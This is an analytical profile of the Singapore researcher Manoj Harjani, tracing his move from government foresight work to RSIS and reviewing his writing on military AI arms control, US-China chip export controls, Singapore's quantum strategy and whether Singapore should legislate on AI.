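# Manoj Harjani: career and writing on technology policy and military AI

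## From the Singapore Public Service to RSIS

Manoj Harjani is a researcher in Singapore who writes about technology policy and how states might govern the military use of artificial intelligence. He is a Research Fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), where he also coordinates the Military Transformations Programme (MTP), a small research group on technology and armed forces. He held both posts on 6 July 2026, when RSIS published the short paper *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*. (REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits that began in 2023.) The author note in Nachiappan's *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (June 2026) lists the same titles.

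RSIS is a graduate school and think tank within Nanyang Technological University. Its five research centres cover defence and strategy, national security, political violence and terrorism, security threats other than war, and cooperation among states. The government pays attention to its work. In September 2026 the defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, gave a lecture for the school's 30th anniversary, which CNA covered in *RSIS can help reduce risk of miscalculation amid geopolitical tensions* (2026). Chan said that the school's job of giving policymakers candid, forward-looking analysis never ends, as Devaraj reported in *RSIS must help Singapore stay one step ahead* (2026). Harjani, a former official, therefore writes partly for officials.

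### Futures work in government

Harjani has a Bachelor of Arts in Political Science from the National University of Singapore. His first employer was the Singapore Public Service, where, according to his RSIS staff profile, he worked for the Ministry of Trade and Industry, the Centre for Strategic Futures and a team at the Public Service Division. The profile has no dates, and its order may not be strictly chronological.

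Harjani did futures work in the first two places. Futures thinking, or foresight, means studying several ways the world could develop, so that a plan does not depend on one of them coming true. Scenario planning is a common technique for this, in which planners work out several accounts of the future instead of a single forecast. According to RSIS, Harjani's jobs involved analysing long-term trends and building up the public sector's capabilities in futures thinking and scenario planning.

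Harjani worked to develop foresight capabilities at Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry and in the Strategy Group of the Prime Minister's Office, according to Alex Fergnani of the National University of Singapore's business school, who introduced a talk by Harjani in *Futures Thinking Applied to Different Organizational Contexts* (2023). A staff biography in the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight 2017* (2017) suggests that the ministry had its own Futures Group from about the mid-2000s, but it is unclear whether Harjani was in it.

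The Centre for Strategic Futures, the government's think tank and foresight unit, is part of that Strategy Group. Its mission, as set out in its *Who We Are*, includes studying future trends and building the public service's capacity to anticipate them. Building that capacity involves a good deal of teaching. The centre's *Foresight 2014* (2014) describes FutureCraft, a set of courses open to its new staff and to futures officers from other agencies. One course took officials through scenario planning, from defining the main concern and analysing the forces driving change to building a framework of scenarios, writing the scenarios up and turning them into strategy.

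The dates of Harjani's time at the Centre must be inferred. Neither the 2014 nor the 2017 report lists him on its team. According to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight 2019* (2019), the Centre opened in early 2009 and joined the Strategy Group on 1 July 2015. Fergnani's wording therefore suggests that Harjani worked there after the Centre joined the Group, unless Fergnani was using the current name for an older post. By June 2020 Harjani was writing for RSIS. It seems most likely that he worked at the Centre sometime between mid-2017 and 2020, though a short stint between two team lists would also fit.

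Technology already took up much of the Centre's attention. For a scenario exercise in 2015–16, its staff made a deck of cards, one for each driving force, showing the current situation, what was already settled and the critical uncertainties. The team sketched several paths for one of these forces, "human substitution", in which machines take over people's work. On one path, highly autonomous technology replaces most mid-level jobs and inequality rises. On another, safety and ethical worries provoke a regulatory backlash, so workers keep their jobs but wages stagnate. On a third, adoption is slow enough for people to learn new skills. *Foresight 2017*, which describes the exercise, also contains an essay on who should answer for AI systems that act in ways their developers did not foresee. None of this is Harjani's own work, but it suggests what futures officers in Singapore were reading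 and arguing about in those years.

His work at the Public Service Division, which is also under the Prime Minister's Office and oversees the government's workforce, was more practical. He joined a team there that led an initiative to build public servants' digital capabilities. RSIS does not specify his role in it.

### The Future Issues and Technology cluster

At RSIS, Harjani first worked in the Future Issues and Technology cluster, a research group on science, technology and national security. He was there in September 2021, but the month he joined is not public. The cluster's staff look for subjects that could become new research areas for the school, and they build contacts with scientists and with researchers whose ideas are not yet mainstream. RSIS says its current subjects include AI, data, space, biotechnology and quantum technologies. Harjani's task was to build up the school's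 research agenda and networks in this area, which was similar to his government work of spotting issues early and getting other people to take them up.

Harjani's shift from foresight to technology policy is visible in the titles of his publications. His earliest piece on the cluster's publication list, dated 16 June 2020, is about early warning systems after the pandemic, a typical subject for a futures officer. Three weeks later he published an article on 5G mobile networks and "techno-nationalism". In 2021 he wrote about facial recognition, data privacy and the European Union's AI legislation, and in 2022 about quantum computing and India's plans for 6G.

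Harjani's author notes list his posts but do not explain why he left government for research or settled on technology. In the talk that Fergnani introduced, Harjani himself discusses how organisations use futures thinking. The written record supports at most a plausible path from general foresight work to a project on digital skills, and then to a research post that called for someone who could do both.

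Harjani co-wrote 15 of the 21 pieces RSIS lists under his name for 2020 to 2023. He wrote two of the 2020 articles, on Singapore's position between American and Chinese technology, with Shashi Jayakumar, a former leader of the cluster. In September 2021 he and Hawyee Auyong published a commentary on safety rules for Singapore as a "living lab" for AI. Nearly all 21 pieces are short commentaries or newspaper articles, but they include one journal article and one chapter in an edited volume.

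### The Military Transformations Programme

Harjani became coordinator of the MTP between April 2022 and April 2024, though he may have joined the programme earlier. Michael Raska, a scholar of military innovation, was still coordinator in April 2022, according to a notice for RSIS's *Ukraine's Lessons in Total Defence for Singapore* (2022). By April 2024, Harjani was listed as coordinator in *Manoj Harjani*, his author biography at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank that published some of his commentary.

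The MTP dates from 2003 and belongs to the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies, one of the school's five centres. It studies what happens when armed forces develop, adopt and use technologies that could transform warfare. RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme* sets out the programme's priorities. One is military innovation, looking as far ahead as 2040. Another is which armed forces gain an advantage from new technology and how this affects regional stability. The third is governance, which includes legally non-binding norms, arms control, talks between states and the application of international law. Most of Harjani's recent writing on military AI falls under governance.

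The programme's staff list has three people besides Harjani, including Mei Ching Liu, an Associate Research Fellow. She has written about oversight of AI-based decision-support systems, which advise military personnel, for example by proposing targets, but leave the formal decision to a person. Harjani and Liu co-edited the report of the programme's fourth annual conference. The report is the fullest public account of how the MTP works.

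The conference, held at a Singapore hotel on 7 and 8 November 2024, was about arms control and whether it can survive disruptive technologies. Arms control is restraint agreed between states on the development, number, character or use of weapons. Harjani and Liu (2025) record in *Navigating Uncertainty* that the first day consisted of panels on existing arms control, military AI, cyberspace and outer space. The keynote speaker was Flávio Soares Damico, a Brazilian ambassador who had chaired the United Nations' expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human action. Ng Pak Shun, a brigadier-general from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, gave the closing remarks. The report also has biographies of professors from Peking University and the US Naval Postgraduate School, a Microsoft director and a former legal adviser to Russia's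 space agency. Much of the programme's work is bringing such people together with Singapore's own officials.

### Four Futures for arms control

On the second day, participants split into two workshops. The first used Four Futures, a quick form of scenario planning that needs little preparation and no prior expertise. Like most scenario planning, it started from one focal question: what will arms control for disruptive technologies look like in 2034?

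Traditional scenario planners would now spend weeks or months researching the forces at work and deriving scenarios from them. Four Futures skips this step by supplying an archetype, or broad shape, for each scenario. In "continued growth", the fundamental drivers of the present stay in place. In "collapse", the present system declines or breaks down. In "limits", also called "discipline", people hold to a dominant set of values. In "transformation", there is a fundamental break with the present. The organisers reframed all four in terms of arms control and gave participants a "continued growth" scenario as a reference, leaving the other three to them.

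Small groups then had 35 minutes for discussion and 45 minutes to build their scenario. They only had to outline the story, and the organisers called this outline a wireframe. After a break, the groups presented their outlines to each other for about an hour, and the morning ended with an open discussion.

The report summarises the results but does not include the outlines. Participants thought private companies would matter more, because firms can already affect a war by giving or withholding their help. They expected rivalry between states to keep driving events and thought a catastrophe might speed up agreement on new arms control. One scenario began with an arms control regime that keeps pace with technology. The participants who wrote it supposed that the growing role of private chipmakers could weaken America's incentive to defend Taiwan, that confidence in American security guarantees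 would erode, and that Western-centred arms control would suffer in turn. They still did not expect the regime to collapse, citing the aftermath of the Second World War.

The chain from successful arms control to weaker alliances at least makes people re-examine what they take for granted. The staff of the Centre for Strategic Futures had argued in 2017 that a scenario exercise succeeds if it does this, whether or not the scenarios come true. The exercise was not meant to produce a forecast, and the chain would be a weak one, since each step needs an argument that nobody could supply in 45 minutes.

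The Centre had used the same four archetypes in its 2015–16 exercise, crediting the futures research centre in Hawaii and an article by the futurist Jim Dator. Harjani may well have carried the method from government to RSIS, but he and Liu do not name the workshop's designer, and at least one other person at the conference had also worked at the Centre. Tiana Desker, a former deputy head of the Centre, oversees arms control policy at the Ministry of Defence and runs scenario exercises there.

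### Norms or treaties

The other workshop dealt with obstacles to arms control. It opened with an icebreaker called the Polak Game, in which participants said how they felt about the future impact of disruptive technologies on arms control and how much influence they thought countries had over the outcome. Most were pessimistic about the impact and thought countries had little influence, because private companies drive the technology and treaties lag behind it. They added that many companies developing military technology have close ties to states, which gives governments some influence.

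The groups then listed seven barriers, including a lack of political will, mistrust between states and the knowledge gap between engineers and policymakers. The two they ranked as most serious were geopolitical rivalry and the fact that technologies such as AI have both civilian and military uses.

Participants generally agreed that legally binding instruments, such as treaties, might not be the most effective remedies. Because they wanted to keep the benefits of the technologies, they preferred norms, which states could develop through political declarations, national strategies and regional groupings.

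That was the participants' view, as recorded by two rapporteurs. Harjani only edited the report, with Liu, so the passage is not evidence of his own position, which has to be found in the papers he signed. The view did not represent the whole conference either. Panellists on the first day had disagreed about whether cyber operations need binding rules, and those on the space panel wanted both binding rules and voluntary norms. The afternoon before the workshop, its participants had also heard Ng recommend norms and declarations, but as first steps towards more formal regulation. Harjani and Liu do not say how many people took part.

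The 2024 meeting is the latest annual conference that RSIS lists for the programme. This is weak evidence that none has followed, because the web page may not be fully up to date. Its staff section includes a visiting fellow for May and June 2026, but its publications stop at June 2025. The programme's calendar for February 2025 lists a webinar on space and cyber security and a three-day Asia-Pacific consultation on how international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, applies to LAWS. That April, Harjani was the sole speaker at ISIS Malaysia's *Military AI governance amid geopolitical rivalry* (2025), a morning session in Malaysia on what the rivalry means for Southeast Asia.

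## Southeast Asia between American and Chinese technology

Harjani has written about the technology rivalry between the United States and China since his first months at RSIS. Six short pieces, published between October 2020 and March 2026, show how his view developed. They are commentaries for officials and general readers, and their value lies in their arguments, since they draw on news and published figures.

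### Chinese investment in Singapore

In 2020 the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all announced investments in Singapore, while the first Trump administration was trying to push Chinese technology out of other countries' networks. *Between Byte and Bark*, which Harjani and his colleague Shashi Jayakumar wrote and RSIS published on 16 October 2020, examined how the investments might disadvantage Singapore.

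They argued that neutrality would get harder whether or not Chinese technology was dangerous, because the United States and China had begun to use legal tools for strategic ends. One American tool was the Entity List, which lists foreign companies that American firms may supply only with an export licence. Another was the Clean Network initiative, which began as an effort to keep Chinese 5G equipment out of US diplomatic communications and grew to cover apps, cloud services and undersea cables. China was planning its own blacklist and had extended its export controls to AI.

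Harjani and Jayakumar took some of the American worry seriously, because Chinese law compels companies to comply with requests from state intelligence agencies and the Communist Party was tightening its supervision of private firms. They were less convinced by the alarm over TikTok, since far more valuable data is easy to get elsewhere. Their best evidence that the facts of a threat might not matter is the US government's 2018 decision to stop Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore, from buying its American rival Qualcomm. The government apparently feared that the sale would weaken the US against China in 5G, although China had no part in the deal.

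Harjani and Jayakumar advised Singapore to decide for itself what the threat is. It already had interagency committees that could vet technology from any country. The two writers wanted a wider idea of national security that also covers slow social effects, such as persistently slanted foreign platforms dividing groups that see different media. This is the weakest part of the piece, because they give no example of such division and no way to recognise such a slant, and the committees discuss these matters in private. Their forecast that the United States would leave neutral countries less room has proved much more accurate, although the pressure eventually came over chips.

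### Diversifying without choosing sides

Seven months later, in *Is Southeast Asia ready for a US-China tech decoupling?*, Harjani (2021) asked the same question about the whole region. He describes decoupling as the unravelling of the two countries' technology ecosystems, most visibly in semiconductors. He cites research published by the International Monetary Fund estimating that key economies could lose up to 5% of GDP.

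Harjani's answer is roughly that Southeast Asia is not ready as a bloc, but its governments will manage individually. To counter protectionism, the region would need common digital rules, and its regional association, ASEAN, was slow to turn discussion into coordination. In January 2021, ASEAN had adopted a voluntary data management framework and voluntary model contract clauses. Harjani welcomed them and thought it unrealistic to expect binding laws like the European Union's. Singapore had acted on its own, signing digital economy agreements with Chile and New Zealand and then with Australia.

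Chinese infrastructure was spreading in the region. Alibaba Cloud had run data centres in Malaysia since 2017 and in Indonesia since 2018, while American cloud companies mostly served Southeast Asia from Singapore. Huawei and ZTE were still building telecoms networks despite American efforts to have them banned. Some governments had added other suppliers, but Harjani did not think this meant they were choosing a side. He advised the United States to go beyond containing China and find a strategy that does not alienate countries outside the group of "techno-democracies".

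The United States has since done nearly the opposite. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, announced new rules on AI chips. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rules require a licence to sell advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the department considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Large data centres anywhere will also need a licence to offer computing power to companies based in China, according to Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. BIS had already made clear in May that its licence requirements apply to Chinese-owned companies abroad, as the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explained. Those requirements would cover the Singapore offices of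 the firms Harjani and Jayakumar wrote about in 2020.

The new rules came days after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that allegedly funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025 but used only 1% of the chips, because most go straight to other countries, according to Tham (2026) in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against firms that use Singapore to evade them. He also offered to facilitate American checks, as Singapore had done in June 2025 when BIS inspected Megaspeed.

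Neighbouring countries reacted similarly. Ang reports that a Thai vice minister promised closer scrutiny of data centres, that Malaysia was checking whether imported chips had been re-exported, and that Indonesia was asking its industry about the likely impact.

Harjani was right about these governments' behaviour. They looked for terms on which they could keep trading instead of siding with the United States or China. But his main example in 2021 was 5G, where a buyer could choose between Chinese and European equipment and the United States could only try to persuade. For advanced AI chips, the dominant maker is American, so the US government can dictate whom a data centre in Malaysia may serve. Diversifying is little help if the alternative supplier is years behind. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rules could "snuff out" the region's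 data centre boom. Noor (2025), a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, may be right that decades of dealings between China and ASEAN are a good basis for deeper cooperation on technology, but that cooperation would not replace the American chips.

### What the chip controls restrict

In his 2024 Lowy Institute piece *Are US export controls making China's chip industry more innovative?*, Harjani asks whether the same controls, meant to hold China back, have instead led its chip industry to innovate more.

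The main US controls date from 7 October 2022 and cover advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, published by the American think tank CSIS, says the US government wanted to deny China high-end chips for AI, the tools to design and make such chips itself, and the components to build its own chipmaking machines. The US tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024, and allies adopted similar ones.

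The industry names each generation of chips in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer, denser chip. The 2022 controls set their threshold at 16nm to 14nm. But in August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7nm chip from SMIC, China's top chipmaker, and by April 2024 there were reports that 5nm chips would follow that year.

SMIC did this with older machines. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and shorter wavelengths print finer detail. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China cannot buy them. With the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, a chipmaker has to split a fine pattern into several exposures. Each exposure takes time and must line up with the last, so each wafer yields fewer working chips. In a hypothetical case where a wafer costs 50% more to process and yields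 half as many working chips, each working chip costs three times as much.

### Cost and political stakes

Some analysts doubted that SMIC's 7nm process was commercially viable. Harjani replies that cost matters less when the political stakes are high. A private firm might give up on a process that wastes so many chips, but SMIC has state backing, and each chip it makes this way shows that China can defy the controls. In September 2023, China had announced a third round of its main chip investment fund with a target of 300 billion yuan, up from 200 billion in 2019 and 138.7 billion in 2014.

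This was a change of emphasis, and perhaps of opinion. Seven months earlier, Harjani (2023) had written in *China's Chip Industry* that the cost of such chips "cannot be sustained indefinitely, even with state support". The same article reports that the US government approved 94% of licence applications for sales to companies on the Entity List in 2020, and still approved 70% in 2022. Between November 2020 and April 2021, it approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei and $42 billion for SMIC. Some of China's progress under the controls may therefore have come from technology it bought legally rather than its own innovation.

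Harjani did not conclude that the controls had failed. They affect only a small part of what China's armed forces can field today, because most existing military systems use older chips that China can already make. But China's military expects future wars to depend on AI, and the lack of EUV machines will make it harder to meet its demand for advanced chips. Harjani thought making 3nm chips with DUV machines could be impractical, and he suspected that heavy state direction would eventually hurt Chinese innovation. He advised the United States to keep adjusting the controls and to consider designing chips whose hardware can enforce them.

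Harjani doesn't quite answer the question in his title. Making a 7nm chip without EUV takes real engineering skill, but foreign rivals had made 7nm chips years earlier and more cheaply, so his evidence supports a case for persistence better than one for innovation.

Critics of export controls have a stronger case than the one Harjani considers. Without the controls, Chinese companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips and tools. The controls gave local suppliers captive customers, whose purchases now fund better products, while American firms lose revenue that funds their research. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that this loss of market share could undermine American competitiveness over time. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, also from CSIS, reports a projection that domestic firms' share of China's AI chip market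 would reach 50% in 2026.

The damage may also be hard to undo. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing case by case the sale to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, instead of presuming denial, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The Chinese government still urged companies to avoid American chips unless absolutely necessary.

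Harjani says little about captive customers or lost American revenue, though both matter. Still, a large share of a protected market does not prove that the chips are good. China was also pursuing self-reliance long before 2022. It launched the first round of its chip fund in 2014 and an industrial plan in 2015. The controls sped this up, but nobody can measure by how much.

### Chinese chips in late 2026

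Harjani's technical forecast has mostly held. Lee (2026) reported in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025, performed like a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Lee (2026) reported in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of the Kirin 9030 found SMIC's process was still 7nm-class, denser than before but well behind global peers in efficiency. So Harjani was too quick to treat the step to 5nm as unsurprising. By October 2026 Chinese chipmakers were approaching 5nm-class production without EUV, but experts told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, that going further was unlikely to be worth the cost, which is close to the limit Harjani described.

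His statement that China's advances depend "entirely" on foreign technology now looks weaker. China has reportedly developed its own DUV machines (Killian, 2026, *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*). If they work in mass production, the United States could no longer achieve much by cutting off China's access to foreign ones. The new machines would not solve the 3nm problem, which comes from DUV itself.

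For AI, a country can partly make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Huawei plans to upgrade its AI processors every year through 2029 and improve the links between them, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that tighter limits on access to Nvidia chips, together with curbs on copying the abilities of American models, could widen the American lead in AI through 2027. If so, the controls are starting to take effect where Harjani expected.

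The US government has kept adjusting its controls, as he advised, but loosening them in January and tightening them in November looks more like improvisation than calibration. His idea of enforcement in hardware resembles the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. It was still going through Congress in April 2026, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Location checks could help with smuggling of the kind alleged against Megaspeed, but they would do nothing about remote access, because customers in China can use chips that stay in authorised locations.

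### Singapore's quantum strategy

Quantum technologies control individual particles for computing, secure communication and precise measurement. Singapore has funded research on them since the early 2000s, and in May 2024 it launched a S$300 million National Quantum Strategy. Harjani reviewed the strategy's first year in *Singapore’s National Quantum Strategy Turns One* (RSIS, 2025).

The money supports four lines of work:

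- **Research:** the Centre for Quantum Technologies, founded in 2007, became a national centre in January 2025, with branches at three universities and the government's research agency.
- **Engineering:** new programmes develop quantum sensors and processors.
- **Industry:** national facilities work with companies on uses in finance, drug discovery and logistics.
- **Talent:** scholarships will pay for up to 100 PhD and 100 master's graduates over five years.

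Harjani saw progress on all four lines of work. His main criticism is that the strategy aims to make Singapore a "leading hub" without defining the term or explaining how to judge the return on the S$300 million. In November 2024, an opposition MP had asked for measurable five- and ten-year milestones, and the minister replied by discussing the same four lines of work (Leader of the Opposition, *National Quantum Office’s Primary Scientific Mission and Five- and 10-Year Milestones*, 2024).

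Harjani acknowledged that numerical targets can cause tunnel vision and may not reflect real progress. Australia offers an alternative by naming the indicators it will track without setting a target for each. He also wanted routes into the industry for people without a postgraduate degree, and more attention to ethics. He thought Singapore could lead on regional standards and sell quantum computing as a service to neighbours that cannot build their own machines.

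The milestones were still missing in March 2026, when RSIS published *Southeast Asia's Rising Quantum Ecosystem* by Harjani and Kashmiraa Pandit, an intern. By then Singapore had raised its overall research budget from S$28 billion to S$37 billion for the next plan, but the quantum share was not yet clear. Six of ASEAN's 11 members had national quantum initiatives. Harjani and Pandit worried that Singapore's high cost of living would make it harder for the country to keep talent.

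In 2025 Harjani thought quantum technology might escape the US-China rivalry over AI and chips, since supply chains were still forming and military uses were at an early stage. In 2026 he and Pandit described it as increasingly entangled in export controls and investment screening. They advised Singapore to watch which partners its neighbours choose, and noted that Australia, the European Union, Japan and South Korea are possible partners besides the United States and China. This is the diversification Harjani described in 2021. Judging by what happened with AI chips, it will work only as long as no single country controls a part that everyone needs.

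## Should Singapore legislate on AI?

Singapore has little control over which AI chips it can buy, but it can set its own rules for how companies use AI. So far it has left most of those rules voluntary. Harjani and a co-author called for legislation in 2021. He returned to the subject in two essays, from 2025 and 2026, but neither repeated the call nor withdrew it.

### Guidance instead of a general law

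The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. It is a horizontal law, meaning that one statute covers AI in every sector, with extra duties for high-risk uses. Singapore has no such law. Lawyers at the Singapore firm Drew & Napier explain in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) that companies using AI must follow the ordinary law on matters such as safety, personal data and competition. If an AI system causes harm, existing contract and tort law applies. (Tort law covers civil wrongs such as negligence.)

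The government supplements this with guidance. Its Model AI Governance Framework, published in 2019 and revised in 2020, advises companies on using AI in a fair, explainable and transparent way. In 2022 it released AI Verify, a toolkit companies use to assess their systems against 11 ethical principles. The toolkit's software runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, and its process checks cover the company's procedures. Later frameworks cover generative AI (2024) and AI agents (January 2026), which plan and carry out tasks without constant human direction.

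No law obliges a company to use any of this. An agency can rewrite guidance much faster than Parliament can amend a statute, but a company with a bad system can decline to test it.

### The 2021 call for safety rules

In the same week of 2021, the EU published the first draft of its AI rules and the US Federal Trade Commission told companies that existing laws against unfair, deceptive or discriminatory practices also apply to AI. Harjani and Hawyee Auyong, an independent researcher, responded that September in *Singapore’s AI ‘Living Lab’*, published by RSIS. Singapore wanted to be a "living laboratory" where companies develop AI applications for export. Harjani and Auyong thought voluntary guidance was sensible while a technology is new, but that Singapore might soon need legislation or regulation to deal with safety. They also pointed out that the Model AI Governance Framework left out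 off-the-shelf software that gains AI features through updates.

Harjani and Auyong based much of their case on public trust, and compared AI with food. Strict, well-enforced food safety standards reassure shoppers and have also helped Singapore's food manufacturers succeed abroad. In a 2019–20 Pew survey, 72% of respondents in Singapore thought the development of AI was good for society. But Harjani and Auyong warned that one bad case could turn people against a whole class of technologies. Their examples were a system that turns out to discriminate and face recognition that analyses people's emotions without their consent.

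They also wanted clearer liability for unintentional harm. A committee of the Singapore Academy of Law had noted the need to define acceptable conduct in law instead of letting the courts work it out over time. A 2020 case described by Chambers suggests why. After an oversight by Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, trading algorithms bought one currency at 250 times the market rate, and Quoine cancelled the trades. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited the mistake, the Court of Appeal looked at what the algorithm's programmer had known. That works for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but it is much less clear what a court should do when a system's makers cannot predict its behaviour.

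Singapore also had no classification of AI systems by their potential for harm like the one in the EU's draft law. Harjani and Auyong thought such a classification would show companies which systems a law would cover and calm fears that the law would stifle innovation.

Their last reason was that Singapore's small home market would force its AI companies to sell to the EU and the US, where safety rules could become a trade barrier.

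The trade argument is the weakest of these. Exporters have to satisfy EU law whatever the law is at home, so a Singaporean statute helps only if it makes firms prepare earlier or if the EU accepts checks done in Singapore. The American half of the argument mostly no longer applies, because the US has turned towards deregulation. Singapore has also made compliance cheaper without a statute. It mapped AI Verify onto an American risk framework in 2023 and an international standard in 2024, so companies can reuse much of the same work.

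The food comparison is better, but it doesn't quite make the case for a statute. A food inspector can measure the bacteria in a sample and compare the result with a known limit. Nobody had comparable tests for most AI systems in 2021, so a law requiring "safe" AI would have been hard to enforce. On this reasoning Singapore was right to build tests first, and it is still building them. According to the Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a May 2026 revision of its National AI Strategy, a government-backed scheme had by then arranged independent tests of 30 real applications in 14 sectors, and Singapore was helping to develop an international standard for testing generative AI.

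The case for law is strongest on liability. A voluntary framework may influence what a court regards as careful behaviour, but it cannot give an injured person a right to compensation. Harjani and Auyong argue for a law but do not say who should be liable, which agency would enforce the rules or what the penalties would be.

### Three challenges in 2025

Harjani returned to the subject in summer 2025 with *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, an American policy magazine. He begins with a panel at Davos, where the television journalist Haslinda Amin called Singapore "pretty relaxed" about regulating AI. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, replied that the country had an elaborate code of conduct and a "very light touch in terms of regulation".

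Harjani observes that Amin's description assumes a law like the EU's is the gold standard. He is less favourable to the EU's approach here than in 2021, when he and Auyong recommended its risk classification. He still doubts that voluntary guidelines on top of existing law are enough. He also thinks Singapore is unlikely to be able to stay relaxed, though this is a prediction that regulation will tighten, not a recommendation.

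He also writes that Singapore has no laws or regulations "specifically addressing AI". This was already slightly wrong, because a law against deepfakes of election candidates had come into force that January, and it mentions artificial intelligence by name.

The essay sets out three challenges. One is the rivalry between China and the United States, which Harjani has worked on since 2020. He adds that the regional order centred on ASEAN could be unravelling, since Indonesia joined the BRICS group of emerging economies in January 2025 and three other ASEAN members were interested in joining. This evidence is weak because a country can belong to both ASEAN and BRICS.

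Another is the social disruption technology causes in Singapore. Many elderly Singaporeans are ambivalent about digital services, scams are a growing threat, and people worry about their jobs. DBS, the country's largest bank, had said it would cut about 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years as it adopted AI. It expected to create 1,000 AI-related jobs, but Harjani doubts that displaced workers can easily move into them.

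The last is the safety and reliability of AI systems, where he is mainly concerned with deliberate attacks. In an adversarial attack, someone manipulates a system into making a mistake, for instance by altering what a camera sees so that the software misreads it. Harjani's examples are self-driving vehicles and doors that open by face recognition. He writes that such attacks are hard to detect and that effective defences are still lacking. He recommends starting from a list of attacks and possible defences that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2024, and extending existing cybersecurity rules to AI where possible.

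This nearly reverses his emphasis in 2021, when he and Auyong urged Singapore to look beyond malicious actors to the harm AI can do even when it works as intended. By 2025 he thought the discussion had concentrated on unintentional harm, especially bias, and had neglected intentional misuse. The two positions are compatible, since each time he was pointing out what others were overlooking, but they suggest different rules. Rules on bias mostly govern how a company treats its customers, while rules on attacks govern how it secures a system against outsiders.

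Harjani does not mention that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency had issued guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024. The guidelines describe best practice from design to disposal, roughly what he was asking for, but they too are voluntary.

### What he says about superintelligence

In the last paragraph Harjani briefly discusses artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He gives its "potential rise" as an example of a development that could cause turbulence "beyond the reach of existing governance levers". He notes that some forecasts put it only a few years away. Countries disagree about how likely these forecasts are, but he says they will need to prepare in some form now. Singapore has "assiduously avoided" the debate and concentrated on problems it can deal with at AI's present stage. He writes that it "remains to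 be seen" whether that will be enough.

Harjani argues only that a government can have reason to prepare for something without knowing whether it will happen. He gives no date or probability of his own, and he does not say how the government should prepare.

Singapore did take part in discussions of advanced AI. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 AI safety experts from 11 countries, who agreed on priorities for research, and it held a second meeting in May 2026. But research priorities don't set out what a government would do if its existing powers failed.

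### A law professor's reply

The magazine printed a reply, *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, in its fall 2025 issue. The signature describes the author as an associate professor of law at Singapore Management University and director of its Centre for Digital Law. Jason Grant Allen holds both posts, according to the centre's website, so he is almost certainly the author.

Allen argues that Singapore's light touch is a political and economic settlement and not merely a way to keep options open, because the country makes it easy for capital and technology to flow through it instead of governing them more directly. Allen also disagrees that innovation needs protection from government. Decades of public money, particularly from the US defence sector, went into the technology behind AI, East Asian governments deliberately built up the chip industry, and Singapore owes its own position to state investment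 and planning. Leaving companies to build AI infrastructure is therefore also a decision by the state. Allen suggests that Singapore may have to reconsider how much latitude it gives technology firms, and might harden the rules for particular sectors as companies deploy AI on an industrial scale.

Harjani and Allen both expect Singapore's light-touch approach to come under strain, and both connect regulation with inequality, public trust and Singapore's position between the great powers. Neither asks for a general AI law in this exchange. They differ mostly on what the light touch is. Harjani treats it as a flexible policy and asks whether it can handle the risks, while Allen asks who benefits from it.

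Allen is right that it is an economic choice, but so was the 2021 proposal, which recommended legislation partly because it would help exporters. Nobody has shown that stricter rules would drive companies away. Amazon Web Services is set to invest S$23.5 billion in Singapore by 2028, and Microsoft is on track to invest S$7 billion by 2029. These investments fit Allen's account, but both companies might have invested under stricter rules too. Finance is a useful comparison, because Singapore remains a leading financial centre even though its regulator penalises firms. Lim, another law professor at the same university, points out in *Assurance as Infrastructure* that the Monetary Authority of Singapore imposed S$27.45 million in penalties on nine financial institutions in July 2025.

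### The limits of a small country

Harjani's third text, "Singapore's AI Governance Approach", is a chapter in the June 2026 volume edited by Nachiappan. He starts with Singapore's rank of seventh among 195 countries in a 2025 index of governments' readiness for AI, which he takes as a sign that it is doing something right. He then goes through what could hold it back.

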